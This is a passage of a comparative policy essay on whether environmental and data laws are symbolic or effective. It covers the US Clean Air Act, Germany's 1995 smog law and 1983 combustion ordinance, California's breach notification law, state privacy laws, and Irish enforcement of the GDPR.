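The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in December 1970, gave carmakers an extra year to meet the limits. Congress postponed them in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. The oil embargo of 1973 and the recession that followed had made costly rules less popular. But manufacturers fitted catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most new American cars from the 1975 model year. By about 1981, some six years late, new cars generally had to meet the original limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

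During the embargo, the EPA struck a similar bargain over lead in petrol. A large lead processor took out newspaper advertisements claiming that the agency's planned rules would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The agency agreed to smaller cuts in the first year and a later final deadline in exchange for a slightly larger total reduction.

In 1981 the Advisory Commission found that the air and water laws of the early 1970s had reduced pollution, but that governments had delayed, extended or missed many of their deadlines. It thought that passing laws that required more than anyone knew how to do ended in failure and disappointment, though it admitted that it was generalising from very few cases. That seems too harsh for the car limits, which stayed in force until a carmaker asked publicly for relief and an administrator or a majority in Congress granted it.

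### The duty that began with a list

Section 112 covered hazardous air pollutants, such as asbestos and mercury, that cause death or serious illness. As written, it was stricter than the car limits. Once the EPA listed a substance, it had 180 days to propose emission standards and about another 180 to finalize them. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, though the agency could grant waivers of up to two years. Each standard had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and the text did not expressly allow the agency to consider cost.

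That wording caused trouble with substances that cause cancer, because the EPA generally assumed that any dose of them carries some risk, so the only completely safe level of emissions was zero. A zero limit on benzene or vinyl chloride, which industry uses in enormous quantities, would have closed factories across the country. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* notes that the Act required fast and strict regulation of listed substances but let the EPA decide what to list. An administrator who listed a substance might have to shut down an industry, but could keep studying it without breaking a deadline, because the deadlines only started once it was listed.

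By 1990 the EPA had listed only eight hazardous air pollutants. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under Section 112* (1994) gives the dates: asbestos, beryllium and mercury in 1971, vinyl chloride in 1975, benzene in 1977, radionuclides in 1979, inorganic arsenic in 1980 and coke oven emissions in 1984. The agency had issued standards for all of them except coke oven emissions. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, add that these standards covered only some sources of each pollutant. They also cite an EPA official who told Congress that the agency had been reluctant to regulate some substances at all because it was unsure whether it could weigh economic consequences. The likelihood of industry lawsuits slowed regulation further, because the agency responded with increasingly elaborate studies.

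John Graham, a policy scholar at Harvard writing while this was still going on, describes Section 112 in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985) as one of several laws of the period in which Congress, no longer trusting the judgement of expert agencies, tried to force them to act through strict duties and short deadlines enforceable in court. Graham thinks that reasonably well-meaning officials responded perversely. They demanded too much proof before listing a substance, put off decisions on known carcinogens, took costs into account by methods of doubtful legality, and lost some control of their priorities to the groups that pressed them to act. Meanwhile the agency was studying 37 "priority" pollutants, including benzene, and estimates of the cancers associated with the whole group ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

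Graham blames the statute for the EPA's apparent foot-dragging, and proposed looser deadlines and explicit permission to weigh costs against benefits. The EPA funded some of this research, so its fairly favorable account of officials is unsurprising. Still, the official's testimony to Congress supports the main claim, as does the similar diagnosis by environmental groups. These groups offered to accept standards based on the best available technology, instead of zero risk, if the agency would list many more substances. Neither the EPA nor Congress accepted the offer.

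John Dwyer's article *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) puts more of the blame on legislators. By voting for a promise of clean air regardless of cost, they could take credit for protecting health without saying how much risk was acceptable. The agency and the courts had to decide that and face the anger over whatever they decided. Dwyer calls such provisions "more symbolic than functional". He means laws that demand too much for anyone to carry out, whereas Newig defines a law as symbolic if its makers could expect it to have little effect. A law fits both definitions if legislators could see that its demands were impossible.

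The record suggests that few legislators in 1970 were looking far enough ahead to see that Section 112 would fail. The Senate committee expected the section to cover only a limited number of substances and named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as candidates. The Environmental Protection Agency listed three of those four within a year. The section became a failure as scientists identified more airborne carcinogens and environmental groups tried to use it against them. Legislators also seem to have done little to claim credit for the section, since the House and Senate bills differed sharply on hazardous pollutants and, as Graham notes, hardly anyone publicised it. The Nixon administration asked the negotiators to delete the section, but they kept it.

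The car limits got most of the publicity and changed a whole industry, while the obscure Section 112 did little. This is nearly the reverse of what Edelman's theory predicts. An honest mistake about a procedure explains the section's weakness in 1970 better than a wish for public approval does.

### The repair

Congress took a long time to fix the mistake. It amended the Act in 1977 but left the basic design of Section 112 alone. By 1983 its own auditors had reported on the delays. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled on the EPA's standard for vinyl chloride, which cut emissions by 95 per cent. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that only zero emissions were acceptable. The court disagreed, but told the EPA that it first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, looking only at health. The agency could then consider cost and technology in deciding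 how much further to go for an "ample margin of safety". The court did not say what an acceptable risk was, so the EPA still had to answer the question that had stopped it in the first place.

In the 1990 amendments, Congress largely took over from the EPA the decision about which pollutants to list. It wrote 189 hazardous pollutants into the statute, working from a list of 224 that a Senate committee had put together in 1987 and the EPA had then revised. The EPA could add or remove substances, but removing one required good evidence that it was harmless, and the agency could not reject a petition merely because it lacked time or staff.

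Congress also changed how standards were set. The EPA now had to sort polluting plants into categories and base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each category were already achieving. For existing plants in a category of thirty or more, the limit could be no weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent. In a smaller category the comparison was with the best five, and a new plant had to match the best-controlled similar plant in the country. The agency could consider cost when setting limits stricter than these minimums. It would assess the remaining risk only afterwards, and tighten the limits where that risk was unacceptable. Environmental groups had offered a similar bargain years earlier.

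The new schedule had 174 categories, with deadlines from 1992 to 2000, and was already out of date when the agency published it in December 1993. But Congress had planned for delay. If the EPA missed the deadline for a category by eighteen months, every large plant in that category had to apply for its own permit, with limits equivalent to the ones the agency should have issued. Delay had spared industry the cost of compliance under the old section, but now it would leave each company to negotiate its own limits, so industry had some reason to want the standards finished.

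Two years after the amendments, Wichers and colleagues suspected that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. They were too pessimistic about how many rules it would produce. By the mid-2000s the EPA had issued technology-based standards for well over a hundred categories of plants, although several years late, compared with standards for seven substances in the two decades before the amendments.

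### Asking for the impossible on purpose

Christopher Giovinazzo (2006) defends overstated laws in *Defending Overstatement*, even though Congress repaired Section 112 by asking for less, which seems to count against them. He accepts that nobody can carry out the Clean Air Act as written, but argues that Congress overstated its demands deliberately because it expected industry to resist and officials to find excuses, and wanted to commit them in advance.

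The main example is Section 109, under which the EPA sets national limits for common pollutants such as ozone. The agency must base these limits on health alone, without considering cost. Read literally, this requirement has the same flaw as Section 112, because ozone has no clearly safe level either. In 2001 the Supreme Court nevertheless unanimously upheld the ban on considering cost. According to Giovinazzo, the system keeps working because the strict language obliges the agency to set a limit, but the agency and the states can be practical and consider cost when deciding how and how fast to meet it. The EPA sets ozone limits well above zero, so meeting them does not require shutting down the economy.

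The same distinction explains why Section 112 failed. The agency had discretion over which pollutants to list, and the strict requirements applied only after listing. An impossible demand can apparently be useful if officials have to start the process, but it does harm if they can choose not to. The theory is weaker on whether officials can always find another way to avoid acting. In 2003 the EPA declared that the Act gave it no authority over carbon dioxide, and the Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2007.

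A law's demands also have to be enforced. Daniels and colleagues argue that the Act owes much of its lasting force to the first two EPA administrators, William Ruckelshaus and Russell Train, both Nixon appointees, and to the courts and congressional committees that kept pressing them. This makes the 1970 contest seem less responsible for the outcome. The aides who talked Nixon out of a veto hoped to soften the Act after he signed it, and a different administrator could have done so.

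The courts had a more striking effect on the National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon had signed on the first day of 1970. The act required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, and many members of Congress probably voted for it as a gesture. Environmental groups then used it in court to delay or stop public works. A year later, a congressional aide told the scholar Richard Liroff that Congress would never have passed the law had it known what it was doing, a remark the Advisory Commission prints. A law passed as a symbol can evidently have effects its makers did not intend if it creates a duty specific enough for a court to enforce and gives outsiders a way to sue.

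### A regional bargain?

In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (2014), the law professor Jason Scott Johnston doubts that the contest for credit explains why the federal government took over. He argues that states with an air pollution problem in 1970 were already dealing with it. These were mostly older industrial states whose residents had become rich enough to want cleaner air. A state that acted alone risked losing factories to the less developed South and West. A federal minimum standard forced those regions to accept similar costs, so it suited industry and workers in the polluted states as well as environmentalists everywhere.

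Competition between regions for industry explains parts of this history that the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie does not. Later rules under the Act required costly equipment at new plants even in regions whose air was already clean, which makes sense as protection for older industrial areas. Associations of cities and counties also supported national standards early on, partly so that one town could not undercut another with weaker rules.

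The claim that states were already coping is harder to accept. Barely two-fifths had submitted a plan under the 1967 act. Officials in Gary, Indiana, a city built by U.S. Steel, feared that the company would shift production elsewhere. They did not consider an air pollution ordinance until 1955 and did not pass one until 1962, when a federal study had already found the city's air to be the worst in the country and state law was about to force the city to act. Johnston's theory would also predict opposition from the states that stood to lose, yet the Senate vote was unanimous and the House had passed its version by 374 to 1. Regional advantage better explains how later Congresses distributed the costs than why politicians competed to propose stricter rules in 1970. The car limits fell hardest on Michigan, one of the older industrial states that, under the theory, the law was meant to protect.

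Daniel Farber, another legal scholar, offered a simpler explanation, which Lazarus (2003) takes as a starting point in *A Different Kind of "Republican Moment" in Environmental Law*. Farber attributed the environmental laws to a "republican moment", a burst of mass political participation. Nearly one American in ten took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. This account is compatible with the politicians' dilemma, because the surge of public demand made credit valuable enough for two cautious politicians to outbid each other. The most vocal demand was already subsiding in 1971, and later amendments loosened parts of the Act. But the limits were already in the statute, and citizens could still go to court over them long after public attention had faded.

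## Germany's smog law of 1995

Germany's summer smog law of 1995 restricted traffic only when ozone readings met a list of conditions, whereas the American car limits of 1970 applied to every manufacturer from a fixed model year. The German law restricted traffic once in the four and a half years before it expired. Newig judges a law by what its makers could expect it to achieve. His main example of symbolic legislation is the smog law, and his example of an effective law is a 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants, mostly power stations. The same coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats governed in both years, so party politics alone can't explain the difference.

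Ozone forms near the ground when strong sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides, largely from traffic, and on vapours from fuel and solvents. It can damage the lungs, especially in children. It takes time to form and drifts with the wind, so the highest readings often come from the countryside.

### Three stations and a forecast

The state of Hesse acted first. In July 1993 its government ordered speed limits of 90 km/h on motorways and 80 km/h on other roads whenever ozone reached 240 micrograms per cubic metre, and a year later it lowered the trigger to 215. The limits were imposed three times in the summer of 1994. According to *Bodennahes Ozon* (1999), a study by Teufel, Arnold and colleagues for Greenpeace, this put pressure on the federal government, which produced its own bill in 1995.

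The bill proposed a driving ban for high-emission vehicles at 270 micrograms. The Bundestag committee's report on the bill, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (1995), shows that the coalition lowered this to 240 after experts testified that sensitive people's eyes and airways became irritated starting at that level. The Greens wanted the ban to apply at 180 micrograms.

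Under the final Act, a ban could take effect in a state only if at least three measuring stations in Germany reached 240 micrograms on the same day. The stations had to be more than 50 but less than 250 kilometres apart, and two of them had to be in that state (one was enough in Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg). Forecasters also had to expect equally high readings the next day. The ban then began at six the next morning and lasted 24 hours.

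The Act exempted cars with modern catalytic converters, newer diesel cars and cleaner lorries. It also exempted buses, taxis, farm vehicles, lorries carrying perishable goods, and commuters who had no reasonable alternative to their cars. Road authorities could excuse further groups, such as people driving to a holiday destination. At 180 micrograms, the authorities were only supposed to ask people to leave their cars at home.

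The Social Democrats and Greens wanted speed limits as well. The Free Democrats, with the Christian Democrats' agreement, replied that the experts had found the effect of speed limits on ozone to be negligible. The Social Democrats claimed that limits would cut ozone peaks by 17 per cent. Teufel and colleagues later estimated that, on a summer day in 1999, the Act's driving ban would cut Germany's hydrocarbon emissions by 9.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for speed limits. The estimated cuts in nitrogen oxides were closer, at 6.3 per cent for the ban and 5.6 per cent for speed limits, so if the coalition thought speed limits too weak, it had some reason to doubt its own ban too.

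The committee expected the Act to cost public budgets almost nothing. The Greens asked whether the government would measure the Act's effects, and they wanted a way to tighten the rules if they failed, which the committee's text did not include.

### One day in August

On 11 August 1998, 18 of the states' stations reached 240 micrograms. Baden-Württemberg, Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate and the Saarland met all the conditions for a ban and barred high-emission vehicles from driving the next day, according to the federal environment agency's *Ozonsituation 1998 in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Umweltbundesamt, 1998). The forecast of high ozone was right, and 26 stations reached the threshold on the 12th. The weather changed that evening and the ozone cleared. According to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, the ban had no effect because of its many exemptions.

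The ban also came too late. Teufel and colleagues analysed readings from about 350 stations between 1990 and 1995 and found that high ozone levels built up during the working week, peaked on Saturday and were lowest on Monday. Stations recorded 1,252 hours above 220 micrograms on Saturdays and 195 on Mondays. Because traffic falls at weekends, they concluded that cutting emissions lowers ozone peaks after one or two days. A ban that starts the day after a peak therefore affects ozone two or three days after the peak, and by then the 1998 episode was over. This was disputed at the time, and a meteorologist told the committee in 1995 that weekend traffic made no significant difference to ozone and that driving bans would not either.

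The high trigger mattered more than the delay. Between 1990 and 1995 stations recorded ozone above 240 micrograms 496 times, but the Act's conditions would have triggered an alarm on only one day, 9 August 1992, in two states. In 1994 Hesse's own rule took effect three times, while the federal conditions would not have led to a ban anywhere. Teufel and colleagues estimated that the Act could reduce ozone above the EU's health threshold by about 0.015 per cent, though their totals imply a somewhat larger effect, still less than half a per cent. Greenpeace was campaigning for a stricter law, but the count of alarm days comes from applying the Act's conditions to official measurements.

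The choice of vehicles was more sensible than the choice of trigger. By 1999, petrol cars without modern catalytic converters did only about 8 per cent of the driving but produced more than half of cars' hydrocarbon emissions. However, Germans were replacing these cars anyway, and the oldest type fell from nearly 30 per cent of the fleet in 1994 to 11 per cent in 1998.

### What the makers could expect

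The coalition never presented the driving ban as the main remedy. In its report, the committee put lasting cuts in emissions first and asked the government for cleaner fuels, stricter exhaust standards and lower solvent emissions. Earlier measures, including catalytic converters and the 1983 ordinance, had already cut annual emissions of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons by about 600,000 tonnes each. The Umweltbundesamt attributes the fall in ozone peaks during the 1990s to lower emissions of both. A member of parliament could honestly have seen the ban as a small addition to a sound policy.

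But the same member could have found out how rarely the ban would apply, because the readings for 1990 to 1994 existed when parliament voted and anyone could have checked them against the conditions. This is strong evidence of a low expected effect, which is half of Newig's definition. For the other half, the political benefit, Newig relied on documents and interviews.

He also studied a third law, the German waste act of 1994, which gave avoiding waste priority over recycling it. The act was almost as ineffective as the smog law, but Newig considers it less symbolic, largely because its makers believed it would help with the growing amount of waste. The interviews matter because, judging by results alone, he would have put the two laws in the same category.

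### When the newspapers stopped

Newig's best-known evidence, from *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (2007), is a comparison of the number of newspaper articles about summer smog with the severity of the problem over time. Coverage fell abruptly after the Act passed. The main source is the left-wing daily *die tageszeitung*, chosen because its full text was available electronically early on. It does not represent German opinion, but three larger national newspapers showed the same pattern.

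Newig's *Public Attention, Political Action* (2004) asks whether there really are "issue attention cycles", in which public concern rises and falls by itself, and proposes a model of attention to political issues. Newig finds it implausible that interest in ozone would have collapsed when it did without the Act, because attention to environmental problems normally declines much more gradually. Concern about the environment was fading in Germany, but too slowly to explain a sudden drop in 1995. The share of people who named the environment among the most important national problems fell from 65 per cent in 1988 to 18 per cent in 2004.

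The weather is a more serious rival explanation. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *Ozonsituation 2000 in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2000), the average station recorded about 20 hours above 180 micrograms in 1995 and fewer than 6 in 1996, so newspapers had less to report. But ozone was also fairly low in 1993, at under 10 hours, and the debate continued, with Hesse introducing its speed limits that July. One mild summer was evidently not enough to end the debate before the federal law. Newig's explanation therefore seems more likely than not, although the weather probably accounts for some of the silence.

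If he is right, the law did little good and also caused harm. Newig warns that when a problem appears to be solved, people become less willing to support measures that would actually solve it. Parliament's other work on emissions continued after 1995, so any such harm was probably limited to short-term measures such as speed limits.

### Sulphur and power stations

In the early 1980s Germans feared that their forests were dying. Many scientists suspected acid rain, which forms partly from the sulphur dioxide that power stations release when they burn coal. Officials had been drafting an ordinance on large combustion plants since November 1977, but it became a political issue only in 1981, when alarm about the forests spread. A new coalition completed it in July 1983, less than a year after taking office.

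The ordinance covered plants with a heat output of 50 megawatts or more. The largest coal- and oil-fired plants, above 300 megawatts, could emit at most 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of exhaust gas, and had to keep most of the sulphur in their fuel out of the air. Existing plants had until mid-1988 to comply, unless their operators agreed to run them for a limited number of hours and then close them. In practice, most large plants had to install equipment to remove sulphur from their exhaust gas, at a cost of billions of marks. Sulphur dioxide emissions from West German power stations fell by roughly four-fifths between the early 1980s and 1990.

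Operators had to meet these limits every day, whatever the weather, and measure their emissions continuously, so inspectors could see breaches. The government issued the rule as an ordinance under an existing law, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. In 1995 the Bundesrat proposed an ordinance on ozone as well, but the coalition refused, arguing that parliament should settle such an important matter itself. The resulting ozone law was weaker than the emissions ordinance, despite parliament's greater involvement.

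### When symbolic laws are likely

Newig explains such differences with a model in which voters, firms, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. A symbolic law becomes more likely when the public demands action but the costs of effective rules would outweigh their benefits. It also becomes more likely when politicians can reassure one group while sparing another, when the subject is hard for voters to understand, and when the rules must reach a large and varied group of people. The two air pollution laws differ on most of these conditions.

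| Condition | Smog law, 1995 | Combustion ordinance, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure to act | High | High |
| Main opponents | Car industry | Electricity companies, economics ministry |
| Main supporters | Voters, opposition parties, some states | Forest owners, farmers, environmental groups, interior and agriculture ministries, Bundesrat, voters |
| Complexity | Ozone forms later and elsewhere, from many sources | Sulphur dioxide comes out of known chimneys |
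| Who had to comply | Millions of drivers | Operators of large plants |

The most important difference is probably who supported each law. Forest owners stood to lose trees, and they could tell whether a rule reduced sulphur. In Edelman's terms, they were an organised group that wanted something tangible, and in this case the public wanted the same thing. People with asthma had no comparable organisation in the smog debate. Three cases from one country cannot show how much each condition matters, particularly since Newig chose two because they looked symbolic and one because it looked effective.

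The last condition, the number of people who must comply, also affects enforcement. Steinebach compared emissions of four air pollutants from road traffic and industrial combustion in 14 wealthy countries, including Germany, between 1990 and 2014. Rules that ordered polluters to meet a standard were associated with lower emissions only where the authorities were well equipped and well organised. The comparison took into account how many authorities shared the work, whether they specialised in the environment, whether central government ran them, and whether private firms took over important tasks. Taxes, tradable permits and information measures, which many scholars expect to work with little enforcement, showed no significant effect under any of these arrangements. The findings are correlations, and countries that cared more about clean air may have built better agencies. They suggest that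 Germany needed competent inspectors for its combustion rules to work. Better policing could hardly have made the smog law effective, because the police had to enforce it on only one day.

### Did Germans want to be deceived?

In the 2007 article, Newig argues that symbolic laws can reflect both deception by politicians and a certain willingness among citizens to be deceived, which he calls societal self-deception. People want clean air and also want to drive, and a law that seems to deal with smog without limiting their driving lets them avoid choosing between the two.

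The polls do not fit the self-deception explanation very well. In a 1993 survey, 72 per cent of Germans supported a general traffic ban in large urban areas once ozone passed certain limits, and 22 per cent opposed it. In another, reported in August 1994, 86 per cent supported speed limits during summer smog, 70 per cent supported a traffic ban then, and 69 per cent wanted a permanent general speed limit. The law that followed had no speed limits. The car industry had fought even temporary ones because it feared a precedent for a general limit on the motorways. On this evidence, lobbying is a simpler explanation, since most voters said they wanted stronger measures than they got.

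However, it is easy to tell an interviewer that one would give up driving on hot days, and people who were deceiving themselves would probably say the same. People's behaviour after the vote is therefore better evidence. The majority that had asked for speed limits did not punish the government for refusing them, and the newspapers soon stopped writing about smog. But ignorance could explain this just as well as self-deception could. Few drivers would have known that the stations had to be 50 kilometres apart, or what that implied. Newig's thesis would need evidence that people suspected the law was empty and preferred not to find out, which polls and article counts cannot provide.

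In February 1999 the environment ministry, by then under a government of Social Democrats and Greens, proposed replacing the driving bans with speed limits triggered at lower ozone levels. No such limits were in force when the Act expired at the end of that year. The incentive to repair the Act had weakened because ozone had not reached 240 micrograms at any station in Germany that summer.

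## Two data laws: breach notification and the GDPR

People rarely see what a company does with their personal data, so a data law can fail without anyone noticing unless it gives outsiders some way to learn what went wrong. California's breach notification law of 2002 does this by requiring organisations to tell people when someone steals their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is much broader and covers almost everything that organisations do with personal data. Other governments have copied both laws.

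### A letter to every victim

The governor of California approved the breach law, the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It applies to state agencies and to any business that operates in California, wherever it keeps its records. An organisation must notify a Californian if an unauthorised person obtains their unencrypted personal information, or if it has good reason to think so. A business can therefore avoid this duty by encrypting its files.

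The origins of California's law do not suggest a very serious purpose. A hacker had stolen information about 265,000 state employees, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), and both chambers passed the bill almost unanimously, according to FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy*. Joe Simitian, a state legislator who co-introduced it, later attributed its passage to accidents that included a spelling error and a page-three news story. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes his reason for wanting a well-defined bill that would probably succeed: "when you're a new state legislator, high prospect of passage is very important". Although Simitian wanted a legislative success, the bill he chose imposed a real duty.

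Enforcing that duty costs the state little because the organisation that lost the data identifies the people affected, writes to them, and pays for the postage, the call centre and often credit monitoring. The state needs no inspectors, and its attorney general, or in some states the victims, can sue an organisation that failed to notify people.

Keeping quiet about a breach is also risky, because other people may find out. Thieves use or sell what they steal, and banks notice when customers with fraudulent charges have all shopped at the same place. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, a home improvement chain, which apparently had not noticed for months. Uber hid a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people for a year, then paid American states $148 million to settle. Germany's constitutional court wanted self-declared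 interest income to be verified, and with breach notification, banks and journalists provide some verification for free. But a company cannot report a theft it never discovers, and the duty to report gives a careless company little reason to look for one.

No other state had such a law in force until 2005. Early that year ChoicePoint, a company that sold information about consumers, admitted that fraudsters had obtained records on what turned out to be 163,000 people. At first it notified only Californians, because only California required notice. Legislators in other states then had to explain to constituents why the company had not written to them. Laws took effect in eight states in 2005 and 19 more in 2006, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state with one.

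States with more identity theft did not adopt breach notification laws any sooner than states with less, which makes the laws' effect easier to measure. Legislators were apparently responding to the news and to one another, not to how much identity theft their own states had.

### Did identity theft fall?

Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. They compared each state with itself before and after its breach notification law took effect, and removed changes common to all states. They also controlled for income, unemployment, population, complaints about other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit reports. The breach laws reduced identity theft complaints by 5.7 per cent on average, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent.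 At an average of $6,383 stolen per victim, that reduction comes to about $87 million a year.

The estimate is somewhat fragile. With complaints measured per head instead of as percentage changes, the fall was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. Nearly all of the effect appeared in the more urban states, and stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. An earlier version of the paper, from 2008, reported no statistically significant effect. Shostack, in *Please read more carefully*, objected to a headline that took this as proof the laws didn't work, arguing that poor data can hide a real effect. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* gives an estimate of 2 per cent from data up to 2007. The estimate grew as more years were added, so either the extra data revealed the effect or the result depends on the period chosen.

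The size of the effect is also a little surprising. The researchers' figure is a 5.7 per cent cut in complaints about all identity thefts, but corporate breaches caused at most about 30 per cent of known cases. The laws would therefore have had to prevent nearly a fifth of the thefts that began with a breach. That seems high, because many people don't act on notification letters. In one survey, 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored theirs, and fewer than a tenth of the people in the ChoicePoint case took up free credit monitoring.

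The laws could also work by making companies afraid of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this using debit card sales at 302 Home Depot shops over 20 weeks around Krebs's report of the breach. The researchers reasoned that angry customers could leave most easily where Lowe's, the chain's main rival, had a shop within three miles. The 188 Home Depots with a Lowe's that close did no worse after the report than the 114 without one. The researchers therefore suspect that disclosure laws are ineffective.

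The evidence is too thin for that. It covers one retailer for about ten weeks after the disclosure, and the sales estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a fall of 15 per cent. The estimate for visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 per cent. However, the comparison would not have shown a fall if customers everywhere had stayed away equally. Breaches also cost companies money in other ways. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and the retailer TJ Maxx estimated that its breach cost $178 million. These laws probably reduced identity theft a little, at almost no cost to the states, and California is still updating its own. Since January 2026, businesses there have had 30 days to send the notification letters, whereas the original law set no fixed deadline.

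### The Virginia model

In 2018 California also passed the first broad consumer privacy law in the United States, and other states followed. These laws typically let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and refuse its sale. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counts 23 states with such a law, after Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined in 2026. This time, most of the states that followed copied a state other than California.

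The template came from Washington state, where lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft pressed legislators to weaken a privacy bill in 2019. The bill failed, but Virginia passed a law based on it in 2021. *The State of Privacy* (2025), a scorecard by the American advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports that an Amazon lobbyist gave the text to the Virginia sponsor. Six more states adopted versions of it. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky senator who had tried for years to pass a stronger bill, testified that everyone told him to follow Virginia and "no one could explain why". A slightly more protective version from Connecticut became the model that lobbyists offered to Democratic states.

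Under the Virginia law, a company may collect any data it mentions somewhere in its privacy policy. People can ask companies to delete their data, but they have to write separately to each of the hundreds or thousands that hold it. If a company ignores them, they cannot sue it. Johnson (2026) compared 21 state laws in another report called *The State of Privacy*, for a think tank that opposes private lawsuits over privacy. Only California's law lets consumers sue, and only over data breaches, for $100 to $750 each.

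Everywhere else, enforcement depends on the attorney general, who in most states can seek up to $7,500 per violation. In ten states, the attorney general must first give the company 30 to 90 days to fix the violation, so a company that gets caught can stop and pay nothing. Attorneys general also have trouble detecting violations. Charges on a stolen card show up on the owner's bank statement, but people have no similar way to notice when a company secretly keeps data it promised to delete.

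EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave nine of the 19 state privacy laws then in existence an F and none an A. California scored highest, with 69 points and a B+, and Iowa lowest, with 4 points. In EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), a deputy director of EPIC said many of the laws "protect privacy in name only". The two groups graded the text of each law against provisions they favour, and did not measure what companies do. Ash Johnson would leave out several of those provisions, including private lawsuits and strict limits on data collection, because she thinks they cost too much, but she agrees that most of the laws share the same core.

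Lobbying explains the weakness of these laws better than a wish for credit does. Connecticut's 2020 bill would have let consumers sue, but its 2022 law did not. Journalists identified 445 lobbyists and firms working for the largest technology companies and their trade groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. A Maryland legislator said she got her own bill back with industry edits that would have turned it into Virginia's. But the two explanations are compatible. A sponsor who only wanted to announce a law had a ready-made text and no powerful opponents, and constituents were unlikely to notice that the law was weaker.

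Some states have since strengthened their laws. Five have ended companies' automatic right to a grace period, leaving it to the attorney general's discretion. In 2026 Delaware cut the number of consumers that brings a company under its law from 35,000 to 10,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. It also banned the sale of sensitive data unless strictly necessary for something the consumer requested. The advertising industry opposed the ban, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). California's governor vetoed a similar ban the same month as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Delaware's weak first law did not stop it from passing a stronger one, but most states that copied Virginia have not done the same.

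### One regulator for the whole EU

The GDPR has none of the enforcement gaps that critics find in the Virginia model. Every member state must have an independent data protection authority, anyone can complain to it for free, and people can also sue. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. However, a procedural rule called the one-stop shop has mattered most for large technology companies.

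Under this rule, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European office. If an Austrian complains about Instagram, for example, the Austrian authority passes the complaint to Ireland, where Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters. The Irish Data Protection Commission investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute.

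The one-stop shop spares companies from satisfying a different regulator in every member state. But Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn all have their European headquarters in Ireland, and their jobs and taxes matter a great deal to a country of about five million people. Although the EU as a whole has reason to enforce its rules against big foreign companies, the one-stop shop gave that task to the member state with the most to lose if these companies left.

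The other authorities have had to push Ireland to impose larger fines. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million, but the Board made it reconsider, and the final fine was €225 million. Ireland did not plan to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the Board insisted on a fine, which at €1.2 billion became the largest under the GDPR. Ireland has now imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its total is almost four times that of France, the next highest, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*.

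### Who has paid

Hardly any of this money has been collected. The Data Protection Commission's published list of its fines, which shows whether each has been collected, gives the following totals up to April 2026.

| Who received the fine | Fines listed | Imposed | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 13 | €4,035 million | €17.5 million |
| Banks, public bodies, charities and others | 22 | €3.3 million | €2.6 million |

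Technology companies have paid less than half of 1 per cent of the fines they owe, while other organisations have paid about four-fifths. A €17 million fine on Meta makes up most of the money collected. The Irish child protection agency has paid three fines, and a credit union has paid one of €5,000.

The reason is that under Irish law, nobody has to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends the process. Every fine above €17 million is under appeal. Delay alone saves the companies only a moderate amount, since at 4 per cent interest, paying five years late reduces the real cost of a fine by about 18 per cent. The larger question is how many fines the courts will uphold. By September 2026 the total had grown to about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

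The investigations are also slow. The Commission's reference numbers appear to include the month in which each inquiry began, and the nine large technology cases that have one typically took more than three years to reach a decision. The longest took six. The newest large fine, €403 million on Google over location data, came in September 2026. That inquiry began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). The underlying complaints went back to 2018. Google had already changed several of its practices by the time of the decision, so the investigation may have had some effect before the fine. Google went to court over the fine in November.

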